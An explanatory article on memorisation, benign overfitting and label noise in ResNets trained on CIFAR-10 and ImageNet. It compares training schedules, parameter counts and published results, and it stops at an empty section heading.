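# Memorisation and generalisation in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

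## The two datasets, the networks, and what counts as memorising

A model generalises when it gives correct answers on examples outside its training set. It memorises when it reproduces a training answer it could not have predicted from the other examples. Image classifiers do both. Most are neural networks, which turn an image into a prediction through many layers of arithmetic. A training program adjusts the numbers in those layers, called parameters, until the predictions match the labels people have attached to the training images. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the networks called ResNets, which won that year's ImageNet classification contest and became a standard choice for later experiments on training.

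Neural networks can often fit every training label and still do well on new cases, though not always. The traditional advice in statistics was to keep a model too simple to do this, because a model that fits the mistakes in its data should do badly on new cases. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on the small dataset CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training images, and it still performed well on new images. They also trained a 50-layer ResNet on the much larger ImageNet for 500 passes through the data, where 90 is common, and the network performed best partway through. They attribute the difference to noise in ImageNet's labels combined with too few parameters per training image. But the dataset, the network and the length of training all changed between the two runs.

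### The datasets

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ILSVRC-2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Images for evaluation | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Resolution | 32×32 pixels | varies; ResNets usually take 224×224 crops |

CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes them as completely mutually exclusive. The dataset's creators left pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck" to avoid overlap.

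"ImageNet" here means the part of a larger collection that the organisers of an annual contest fixed in 2012. The photographs vary in size, so researchers rescale and crop them. A 224×224 crop has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet's classes are also much finer, with 120 dog breeds instead of CIFAR-10's single "dog" class.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the images were labelled. The organisers searched for each class name, along with synonyms and translations, on image search engines. They then showed the candidate images to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, together with a definition of the class, and asked whether each image contained the object. An image entered the class if enough workers said yes. The number of votes required varied by class, so an image might need five to be accepted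 as a Burmese cat but fewer to be accepted as a cat. Workers were not asked what else was in the picture, and each image ended up with exactly one label. Many images could therefore show a second object from the list of classes, even though the organisers' own spot check put precision at 99.7%.

Label noise can mean several things. A mislabelled image has a label for something it does not show. A multi-label image shows objects from several classes but is labelled with only one. An ambiguous image could belong to either of two similar classes, and careful annotators disagree about it. Experimenters also inject noise by replacing some labels at random to study how it affects training. In the extreme case, labels are assigned entirely at random, and a network can fit them only by memorising. Wen and colleagues described ImageNet as having both mislabelled and multi-label images, and they injected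 noise into CIFAR-10.

The contest organisers kept the labels of ImageNet's 100,000 test images private, so researchers measure performance on the 50,000 validation images. On CIFAR-10 they use the 10,000 test images. Many papers use "validation" and "test" interchangeably.

### One name, several networks

The layers of a ResNet are mostly convolutions. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, typically 3×3 pixels, across its input, and each filter produces a map of where some pattern occurs. The number of filters is the layer's width. A residual block consists of two or three such layers plus a shortcut that carries the block's input around them. If the layers compute F(x) from an input x, the block's output is

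y = F(x) + x.

Kaiming He and colleagues added the shortcut to solve a problem with depth. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary 56-layer network had a higher test error than a 20-layer one. Its training error was also higher, which rules out overfitting as the cause. In principle the deeper network could have matched the shallower one by letting its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but the optimiser failed to find that solution. With a shortcut, the optimiser only has to push F towards zero. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the validation error of plain networks from 27.94% to 28.54%, while the same change cut the error of ResNets from 27.88% to 25.03%.

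All ResNets share this block. Beyond it the differences are large, and three designs matter here.

The ImageNet ResNets begin with a layer of 7×7 filters that moves two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling layer that halves the resolution again, so a 224×224 image is reduced to 56×56 before the first residual block. The four stages of residual blocks work at 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels a side, and the number of feature maps doubles from each stage to the next. ResNet-50 uses three-layer "bottleneck" blocks, in which 1×1 filters first reduce the number of feature maps and later increase it, up to 2,048 in the last stage.

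For CIFAR-10, He and colleagues built much thinner networks, the original ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. Each has a 3×3 first layer followed by three stages at 32, 16 and 8 pixels, with 16, 32 and 64 filters respectively.

"ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10" usually means the 18-layer ImageNet design, which has four stages of 64 to 512 filters, with modified opening layers. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) explains that the original opening layers discard too much of a small image and seriously degrade performance. They would shrink a 32×32 image to 8×8 by the first block, and it would be a single pixel by the last stage. Experimenters therefore use a 3×3 first layer that moves one pixel at a time and remove the early pooling, so the stages operate at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. The adapted network is still in use, and *Credal Machine Learning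 for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports training it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) as Wen and colleagues.

Wider layers have far more weights. A single 3×3 layer in the last stage of ResNet-18 has about 2.36 million weights (512 × 512 × 9), more than all 110 layers of ResNet-110 combined.

| Network | Training set | Parameters | Parameters per training image |
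|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 5 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 million | 17 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 34 |
| ResNet-18, adapted | CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 223 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 25.6 million | 20 |

The parameter counts for the three small networks come from He and colleagues. For the adapted ResNet-18, *ResNet* (2025) gives about 11 million parameters. Adding up the layers gives 11,173,962 for the standard version of that network and 25,557,032 for ResNet-50. Restoring the 7×7 first layer in ResNet-18 would add 7,680 weights, so the ratio is about 223 parameters per training image with either first layer.

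The last column gives the overparameterisation ratio r = p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training images. Wen and colleagues' explanation relies on this ratio, which differs by a factor of eleven between their two networks. However, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 has almost the same ratio as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so if the ratio alone mattered, those two should behave alike.

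The number of parameters per image is a crude measure. He and colleagues also trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 19.4 million parameters, or 388 per image, and its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best ResNet-110. Wen and colleagues, whose theory concerns a linear model, said they do not know how its parameter count corresponds to that of a neural network.

### Why loss and accuracy can part ways

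Training is divided into epochs, each of which is one pass through the training set in small batches. The program adjusts the network's parameters after each batch. With the batch sizes He and colleagues used, an epoch takes 391 adjustments on CIFAR-10 and about 5,005 on ImageNet. Training both networks for the same number of epochs therefore uses each image equally often, but adjusts the ImageNet network far more times. The program also crops and mirrors each image at random every time it is used (data augmentation), so the network rarely receives exactly the same pixels twice.

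Training usually reduces the cross-entropy loss. The network assigns a probability to every class, and the loss on one image is −log p, where p is the probability of the labelled class. Accuracy is coarser, because an image counts as correct whenever the labelled class has the highest probability, whether that is 0.4 or 0.999. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by pushing each p closer to 1, even when the network already classifies every training image correctly.

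Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 new images correctly, with p = 0.8 on each, and gets 10 wrong, with p = 0.1 on each, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct class. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.43. After more training, it gets 91 right with p = 0.99 and 9 wrong with p = 0.001. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but the average loss has also risen, to 0.63, almost all of it from the nine misclassified images.

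*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al., 2017) proved that something like this has to happen in a simple case, a linear classifier whose training data can be separated by a flat boundary. Under gradient descent, the direction of the classifier's weights settles on the boundary furthest from the nearest training points, while their length keeps growing like the logarithm of training time. Longer weights make the predicted probabilities more extreme, so the loss on any new example on the wrong side of the final boundary grows without limit, and a single such example is enough to make the validation loss climb.

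The proof does not cover a full deep network, but they saw the same pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also found this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, where test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose.

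In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. They cut the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) tenfold at epoch 150, and the average test loss then rose markedly. The misclassified test images accounted for the whole increase, because the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling.

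That result counts against any unqualified claim that ResNets do not overfit on CIFAR-10, because this one did when judged by test loss. It also affects how to read the ImageNet result, since Wen and colleagues' opening comparison of the two datasets plots loss, which can rise whether or not the network misclassifies more images.

### Four meanings of overfitting

Researchers use "overfitting" for at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

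The mildest kind of memorising is a *generalisation gap*, meaning higher accuracy on training images than on new ones. The 1,202-layer network had a training error below 0.1% and a test error of 7.93%, a gap of nearly eight percentage points. Almost every successful classifier has a gap. A growing gap isn't necessarily harmful, because the gap also widens when training accuracy improves and accuracy on new images stays the same.

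*Interpolation* means that a network fits every training label, or that its training loss is close to zero. Both criteria concern only the training set, but a network can meet them at very different times. Soudry and colleagues' network misclassified only 0.07% of its training images at epoch 400, and its training loss fell by a further factor of nearly 70 by epoch 4,000.

A network has *memorised a label* if it predicts that label correctly only because the image was in its training set. Researchers estimate this by comparing networks trained with and without the image. A network can interpolate and still have memorised few labels. If it classifies 90% of new images correctly, it would probably have classified about 90% of its training images correctly even if each had been left out of training, and memorisation accounts for the remaining 10%. Averaged over the whole training set, label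 memorisation roughly equals the generalisation gap, provided that the training and test images come from the same source, but the gap doesn't show which images the network memorised.

Finally, *deterioration* means that performance on new images peaks and then falls as training continues. Wen and colleagues reported this for ImageNet. Deterioration is relative to the network's own earlier performance, and early stopping, which keeps the parameters from the best epoch, avoids it. It does not require interpolation, since performance can start to fall long before the network has fitted all the training data.

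Kaiming He and colleagues made yet another comparison when they blamed overfitting for the poor performance of their 1,202-layer network. They compared it with a smaller network at the end of training, which does not show whether the larger one had been better at some earlier epoch.

### Two definitions of benign overfitting

"Benign overfitting" has a strict meaning in theory and a looser one in experiments. In the strict sense, overfitting is benign if a method interpolates its training data and its expected error after training on n examples, Rₙ, still approaches the best possible error, R*, as n grows without limit. R* is the error of an ideal rule that knows the true relation between images and labels. If labels are noisy, R* is above zero, because no rule can predict a random mistake.

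In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) named the other outcomes. Overfitting is tempered if the error settles above R* but below that of random guessing, which is 1 − 1/K for K equally common classes, and catastrophic if it settles at the random-guessing error. They trained a wide ResNet to interpolation on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with varying shares of flipped labels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and additional training data did not eliminate the increase, so by the strict definition the overfitting was tempered. They classed networks stopped early as benign under a broader classification that does not require interpolation.

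The outcome theorists can prove depends heavily on the setting. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a result that, for two-layer networks trained on data with flipped labels, overfitting is benign when the number of input dimensions exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples, but only tempered when the input has one dimension.

Wen and colleagues proved their theorems about the strict kind of benign overfitting, but in their experiments they called overfitting benign if "validation performance does not drop while the model fits more training data points". They used this second definition because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have a fixed number of images, so nobody can measure the error as n goes to infinity, and it is hard to know when n is large enough to approximate that limit. They trained for at least three times the standard length to approximate training forever.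 They used the difference in validation accuracy between the best epoch and the last epoch to approximate the distance between the ideal accuracy and the final one.

The second substitution is weaker because it assumes that the best epoch comes close to the ideal. Their theory supports this for a linear model, but nobody can check it directly for a ResNet. If label noise has already hurt the network by its best epoch, the last epoch may look no worse, and the experiment will then count the overfitting as benign when the strict definition would not. But a drop from the best epoch to the last is evidence of harm if it exceeds the normal variation between epochs.

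The three-times rule also applies unevenly. Training on ImageNet lasted 500 epochs, more than five times the common schedule. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 200 epochs, which was about the normal length, since He and colleagues had trained for roughly 164. The CIFAR-10 run is informative because the network had already fitted its training set by the end.

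## What happens when training continues past the usual stopping point

### The CIFAR-10 run and the ImageNet run

Wen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for one complete schedule of 200 epochs, with the learning rate falling from 0.1 along a cosine curve. By the end, the network had fitted its training labels, and its validation loss had not started to rise.

A cosine schedule brings the learning rate close to zero in the final epochs, so the network hardly changes then. The run therefore shows that a ResNet can fit all of CIFAR-10 without getting worse during training, but it does not test what happens if training continues afterwards.

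Wen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for the usual 90 epochs, lowering the learning rate in tenfold steps to 0.001. They then trained it for another 410 epochs, starting at 0.001 and lowering the rate slowly. At the common batch size of 256 images, the extra epochs amount to about two million parameter updates, compared with about 78,000 in the whole CIFAR-10 run. The network fitted more and more of its training set, but its validation loss reached its lowest point in the middle of training and then rose.

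A rise like this can be temporary. Some networks go through *epoch-wise double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single run. Wen and colleagues saw no second fall on ImageNet within 500 epochs, though a much longer run might produce one.

The first version of Wen and colleagues' paper, *Realistic Deep Learning May Not Fit Benignly*, had a different ImageNet experiment, which trained ResNet-101 for 160 epochs. The validation loss rose in that run too. The run was less than twice the common length, short of the three times that Wen and colleagues later adopted as a rule. The two ImageNet runs agree, but both come from the same group.

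Rising loss is also weak evidence that the dataset makes the difference, because test loss rose on CIFAR-10 too in the 350-epoch run by Mukhoti and colleagues. Accuracy is a better basis for comparison. In the first version, Wen and colleagues kept training a ResNet-101 on ImageNet after epoch 89 as a baseline for another experiment, and training accuracy rose while validation accuracy fell. They call the fall dramatic, but they use the word for both ImageNet and a copy of CIFAR-10 with a fifth of its labels flipped, so it is a poor guide to the size of the fall on ImageNet alone.

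None of this requires the ImageNet network to have interpolated, or fitted every training label. In the first version, Wen and colleagues wrote that the test loss increased "as the model further fits the train set", which could happen at 85% training accuracy as easily as at 100%. They also noted that leading networks often do not interpolate their data, despite having more parameters than examples, and left the behaviour of such networks as an open problem. So the CIFAR-10 network had fitted all its training data without getting worse, while the ImageNet network may have started to get worse with many training images still unfitted. Their theorem makes a slightly different comparison, between a classifier that has fitted every label and one stopped early.

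### Longer schedules on ImageNet

The clearest independent numbers come from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), in which Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues examined whether better labels would improve training. As baselines, they trained three standard ResNets on the full, unmodified training set with the usual cross-entropy loss, on schedules of 90, 270 and 900 epochs. They ran each combination of network and schedule three times and reported the median.

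Each network received two scores, one using the original validation labels and one using the ReaL ("reassessed") labels. To make the ReaL labels, Beyer and colleagues had five annotators judge each of several candidate labels for an image, unless a set of existing classifiers had all agreed with the original label. A prediction counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any accepted label. They dropped 3,163 images with no accepted label, which left 46,837.

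| Network | Validation labels | 90 epochs | 270 epochs | 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | original | 76.0% | 76.9% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-101 | original | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-152 | original | 78.0% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ReaL | 82.5% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ReaL | 83.7% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-152 | ReaL | 84.1% | 83.8% | 82.3% |

Training for 900 epochs instead of 270 lowered accuracy in every row. On the original labels, accuracy fell by 1.0 points for ResNet-50 and 1.2 points for each of the deeper networks, or 500 to 600 of the 50,000 validation images. The sampling error of a single accuracy on that many images is about 0.2 points, so the drop is small but too large to attribute to chance in which images were chosen. After 900 epochs, ten times the usual amount of training, ResNet-50 was about as accurate as it had been after 90, and the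 deeper networks were about a point less accurate.

These accuracies were measured at the end of schedules of different lengths, so they do not show whether a 900-epoch network was better at some earlier point in its own training, which would be deterioration in the strict sense. They do show that longer schedules help at first and stop helping somewhere between 90 and 900 epochs. On the original labels, all three networks did better with 270 epochs than with 90, so the customary stopping point of 90 epochs is not where harm begins.

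In the table, ResNet-101 gained 0.2 points between 90 and 270 epochs, which is slightly at odds with the ResNet-101 that lost accuracy after epoch 89. But Wen and colleagues continued training that network from the end of its ordinary schedule, with a small learning rate, and this may be a worse way to use extra epochs than a schedule planned for 270 from the start.

The long-trained networks made more mistakes about what was in the pictures. If they had only been penalised for correct answers that differed from the single official label, their ReaL accuracy should not have fallen. It fell by more than their accuracy on the original labels, dropping 1.3 points for ResNet-50 between 270 and 900 epochs, 1.7 for ResNet-101 and 1.5 for ResNet-152.

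Between 90 and 900 epochs, each network's accuracy fell 0.8 or 0.9 points more on the ReaL labels than on the original ones. ResNet-50 lost 0.9 points on the ReaL labels and only 0.1 on the original labels. One likely reason is that the same process produced the original training and validation labels, so both contain the same biases. A network that learns those biases will match the original validation labels more often without recognising objects any better.

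Beyer and colleagues found strong signs of such habits in other networks. Most images with the ReaL label "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time, but an improved version of ResNet-152 matched it 71% of the time. They did not measure whether longer training strengthens the habit, so it is a guess that it did so in the networks in the table. If the guess is right, accuracy on the original labels understates the harm done by long training.

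Beyer and colleagues wrote that the ordinary setting "overfits for long schedules". They suspected that label noise was the cause, partly because the 900-epoch networks beat the 90-epoch ones once the team had removed images with suspect labels from the training set.

### After the training error reaches zero

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven datasets and continued long after the training error was close to zero. Besides ResNets, they used VGG, an older design without shortcuts, and DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. Their ResNet runs on ImageNet, which have matching runs on CIFAR-10, show what happens after a network has fitted nearly all its ImageNet training labels, a case that the 500-epoch run and the table above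 don't cover.

Training ran for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. It used no data augmentation, which makes the training images much easier to fit. Some labels are inconsistent and may be impossible to fit, so training error was treated as zero once training accuracy reached 99.6% on ImageNet or 99.9% on the other datasets. Test accuracy was recorded at that epoch and again at the last one.

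| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy at near-zero training error | At the last epoch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 87.85% | 88.65% | +0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 88.72% | 89.44% | +0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 91.14% | 91.19% | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13 | 63.03% | 63.85% | +0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 66.19% | 66.21% | +0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-250 | 77.19% | 76.56% | −0.63 |
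| ImageNet | VGG19 | 47.26% | 50.12% | +2.86 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 65.41% | 64.45% | −0.96 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-201 | 65.04% | 62.38% | −2.66 |

Papyan and colleagues presented these results as evidence that training beyond zero error improves test performance. That is a fair summary of all 21 combinations of network and dataset, since 18 improved and the median change was a gain of 0.35 points. But two of the three that got worse were on ImageNet, including the ResNet.

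For ResNets, this is the same contrast that Wen and colleagues reported, but in accuracy instead of loss. Both networks are close to interpolation and neither was trained with augmentation, so a difference in augmentation can't be the whole explanation.

The way Papyan and colleagues chose their learning rates makes the ImageNet drop more convincing. For each network, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on the other datasets, and kept the one with the best test error at the last epoch. This favours runs that finish well, so it probably inflates the gain on CIFAR-10, which is only 72 of 10,000 test images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell even though this selection made a decline harder to find.

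ResNet-152's test accuracy fell at least 0.96 points from its best epoch. The drop may be larger, because test accuracy could have peaked before training accuracy reached 99.6%.

The comparison has its own flaws. Papyan and colleagues cut ImageNet to 600 images per class, a little under half the full set, and picked the depth of each network by trial and error, so the ResNet had 152 layers on ImageNet and 18 on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation and with half the data, ResNet-152 scored about 13 points below the 78% that Beyer and colleagues reached with it. The full dataset showed a similar decline, so the decline was not peculiar to these conditions.

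The smaller training set also raises the ratio of parameters to training images. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, or roughly 100 for each of the 600,000 images. The network still got worse, even though this ratio is five times that of the 500-epoch run.

ImageNet alone does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. VGG gained almost three points on the same images and labels on which the ResNet and the DenseNet lost accuracy. It started from a much lower level, so it may have had more left to learn, but its result means that fitting ImageNet's training labels does not automatically make a network worse. Accuracy also fell outside ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 at the same size, the DenseNet lost 0.63 points, while the ResNet barely changed.

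### Why the network keeps changing

Accuracy on new images can still change after a network has fitted its training labels, because the optimiser keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss. Papyan and colleagues found that these late adjustments follow a regular pattern, which they named *neural collapse*.

Just before its final layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Let h(x) be the feature vector of image x, μ_c the average for class c, and μ the average of all the class averages. A simple measure of how far the features have collapsed is

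(average of ‖h(x) − μ_c‖² over the images x, with c the class of x) / (average of ‖μ_c − μ‖² over the classes c).

As training continues, the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes shrinks towards zero on the training images, so all the training images of cats end up at nearly the same point. The class averages also become equally far apart, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

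Papyan and colleagues suggested that this arrangement improves generalisation, which would help explain why extra training did no harm on CIFAR-10. But the features of the ImageNet ResNet also collapsed while its test accuracy fell, so collapse on the training set cannot be enough to prevent such a drop.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguished the collapse of training-image features from the collapse of new-image features, which earlier work had conflated. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features of the training images collapsed but those of the test images did not. Hui and colleagues also noted that one could build a network whose training features collapse perfectly but whose predictions on new images are random. They concluded that neural collapse mainly describes how the optimiser fits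 the training set. It explains why a network keeps changing after it classifies the training images correctly, but it does not show whether those changes will improve predictions on new images.

### Larger networks and longer runs

On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues' 1,202-layer network had a test error of 7.93%. Five runs of their ResNet-110 averaged 6.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points and a best result of 6.43%. The larger network's error was therefore 1.3 points, or about eight standard deviations, above the ResNet-110 average, although the two networks had similar training error.

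They thought the network was unnecessarily large for such a small dataset, and noted that they had not used dropout or any other strong regulariser. The network also had more parameters per image than the ResNet-18 that Wen and colleagues trained.

This result comes from a single run of the larger network, and ResNet-18's validation curve could still be flat. But it shows that a ResNet can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and, as a result, generalise worse than a smaller network. The best-epoch test would not detect this if the larger network had never done better earlier in training.

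Longer training by itself seems to do less damage than model size. Validation error was still falling between epochs 50 and 4,000 in the convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports on five small networks of different designs, including a 16-layer ResNet, each with about 2.7 million parameters and trained from scratch with augmentation. Four of them ran for 2,000 epochs and a wide ResNet for 1,000. In all five, test error settled at a roughly constant level while training loss continued to fall. The training lengths and schedules were fixed in advance, so nobody could have chosen a stopping point that favoured the result.

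The plateau in those networks shows that training loss can keep falling, even over thousands of epochs, without lowering their accuracy. But they have about a tenth as many parameters as ResNet-50, and their plateau does not show that a ResNet trained on ImageNet would level off too.

### Could reused test sets explain the difference?

Researchers also use "overfitting" to describe the effect of testing many designs on the same images over years and keeping the ones that score best. Those scores may partly reflect a lucky match with the test images, even though no network ever trains on them. This would matter here if it had inflated results on one dataset much more than on the other, or if the 90-epoch schedule had become standard only because it happened to suit ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

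Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for this by building new test sets. They drew 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from its original source collection and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, following the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then evaluated a wide range of existing networks on both the old and new images.

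Every network did worse on the new ones. ResNet-110 fell from 93.5% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0% on ImageNet. A drop of this size might look like proof that the field had overfitted its test sets. However, if years of tuning had produced gains that existed only on the old images, the newest and most heavily tuned networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. A straight line described the relation between the two accuracies well:

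CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are above 1, so each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The rankings hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st among the ImageNet networks on both sets of images, and ResNet-110 moved from 23rd to 24th on CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They could check this for ImageNet because they had asked at least ten paid workers whether each candidate image showed its intended class. When they chose new images to match how often workers had selected the original validation images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. It was 3.2 points lower when they used only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher when they used the images selected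 most often. All three new sets had correct labels, so a modest change in how clearly images show their class can move accuracy by about 14 points.

Reuse of the test set may have inflated every network's score by about the same amount. That would not affect the difference between accuracy after 270 epochs and after 900, because a constant increase cancels out in the subtraction. Reuse also would not explain why a single network gets worse from one epoch to a later one. Past tuning could still have favoured learning rates and other settings that work well for 90 epochs and badly for 500, but that would be a fault in the training recipe.

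A smaller bias of the same kind affects the 500-epoch run. Validation accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, and the best epoch's score is partly luck, so the difference between the best and last epochs somewhat exaggerates the decline. The comparison by Beyer and colleagues avoids this problem because they evaluated every network at the end of a schedule whose length did not depend on its validation curve.

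## How far the training recipe produces the contrast

Wen and colleagues trained their two networks on different data and with different recipes. If ResNet-50 got worse on ImageNet only because of its learning rates, the images and labels would not explain the contrast.

### The two recipes

| Setting | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, epochs 1–90 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, epochs 91–500 |
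|---|---|---|---|
| First learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| How it falls | along a cosine curve | tenfold every 30 epochs | by a factor of 1.25 every 50 epochs |
| Last learning rate | close to 0 | 0.001 | about 0.00017 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |

The paper gives the intervals between ImageNet learning rate cuts in "iterations", but it must mean epochs, because a rate that fell tenfold every 30 batches would be practically zero before the first epoch ended. It also omits the batch size and the data augmentation. The calculations below assume the customary batch sizes of 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet. *probly* (2026) gives 128 for an otherwise identical CIFAR-10 recipe, and *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) gives 256 for a 100-epoch ImageNet recipe.

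The largest difference is how long each network trained at a low learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the cosine schedule kept the rate below 0.001 for only the last 13 epochs, or about 5,000 updates. On ImageNet, the rate was 0.001 or lower from epoch 61 to 500, or about 2.2 million updates.

A low learning rate helps at first. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports that when ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet at a constant rate and the rate was then lowered, training loss dropped suddenly and validation accuracy rose. If the schedule did any harm in the 500-epoch run, it was probably because the rate stayed low for so long.

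Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, offer a reason why that might matter. Each update uses a small batch, so it follows the true slope of the loss only roughly. They write an update as

new θ = θ − ηg + (η/√S)ε,

where θ stands for the parameters, g is the slope over the whole training set, η is the learning rate, S is the batch size and ε is the random error from using a batch. Over many updates, the strength of this noise depends on the ratio η/S. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, and under some simplifying assumptions, they derive

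average loss = (η/4S) × total curvature of the valley.

When two networks have the same loss, the one trained with a lower ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/S) sits in a narrower valley, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. Networks in narrow valleys often generalise worse, although some generalise well.

They also tested memorisation directly, by training small fully connected networks on handwritten digits after giving 25% or 50% of the training images random labels. Among networks that had fitted at least 99.9% of the random labels, those trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/S) did better on new images.

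In the last 410 ImageNet epochs, the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/S) was at least 200 times lower than at the start of the CIFAR-10 run. The ImageNet network therefore did its late fitting under the conditions in which memorising was most harmful in the digit experiment. However, that experiment did not use ResNets, and the ImageNet network had already trained for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1.

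Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was also five times lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The learning rate scales the updates from weight decay and from the loss equally, so the balance between them depends on the weight decay setting. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested lower weight decay on ImageNet in networks with no other protection against overfitting. Reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.00004 lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 79.7% to 78.7%, and that of a 200-layer ResNet from 82.5% to 81.7%. The paper measured accuracy on a held-out slice of the training set, so these scores are not comparable with validation accuracies elsewhere. It did not test the CIFAR-10 value of 0.0005, but the result makes it plausible that weak weight decay contributed to the decline.

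The restart at 0.001 is a less likely cause, because accuracy also falls without a restart. When Bello and colleagues lengthened ResNet-200's single cosine schedule from 90 epochs to 350, validation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8%, averaged over two runs. They attributed the drop to overfitting. Beyer and colleagues' 900-epoch networks also got worse on schedules planned for that length.

Wen and colleagues did not report training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet schedule and weight decay, which would be the most informative control. Without it, their two runs cannot separate the effect of the dataset from that of the recipe.

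### How often each network processes each image

An epoch of ImageNet contains almost 26 times as many images as an epoch of CIFAR-10, so the relative length of the two training runs depends heavily on whether one counts epochs or images.

| | CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | ImageNet, 90 epochs | ImageNet, 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image presentations | 10 million | 115 million | 641 million |
| Presentations of each image | 200 | 90 | 500 |
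| Presentations per class, on average | 1 million | 115,000 | 641,000 |
| Parameter updates | 78,000 | 450,000 | 2.5 million |

Memorising a label depends mostly on how many times its image is repeated during training. The usual ImageNet schedule repeats each image less than half as many times as the CIFAR-10 schedule, even though it involves more than 11 times as many image presentations in total. This is one reason a ResNet normally fits every label by the end of training on CIFAR-10 but leaves many unfitted on ImageNet. The 500-epoch ImageNet run, by contrast, repeats each image two and a half times as often as the CIFAR-10 run.

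The contrast is much weaker when the networks process each image a similar number of times. Beyer and colleagues' 270-epoch networks processed each ImageNet image somewhat more often than ResNet-18 processed each CIFAR-10 image, and they did better on the original labels than networks trained on the other two schedules. Repetition can't explain the whole contrast, though, because the performance of small networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 or 2,000 epochs levelled off without getting worse.

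### Repeated images and fresh ones

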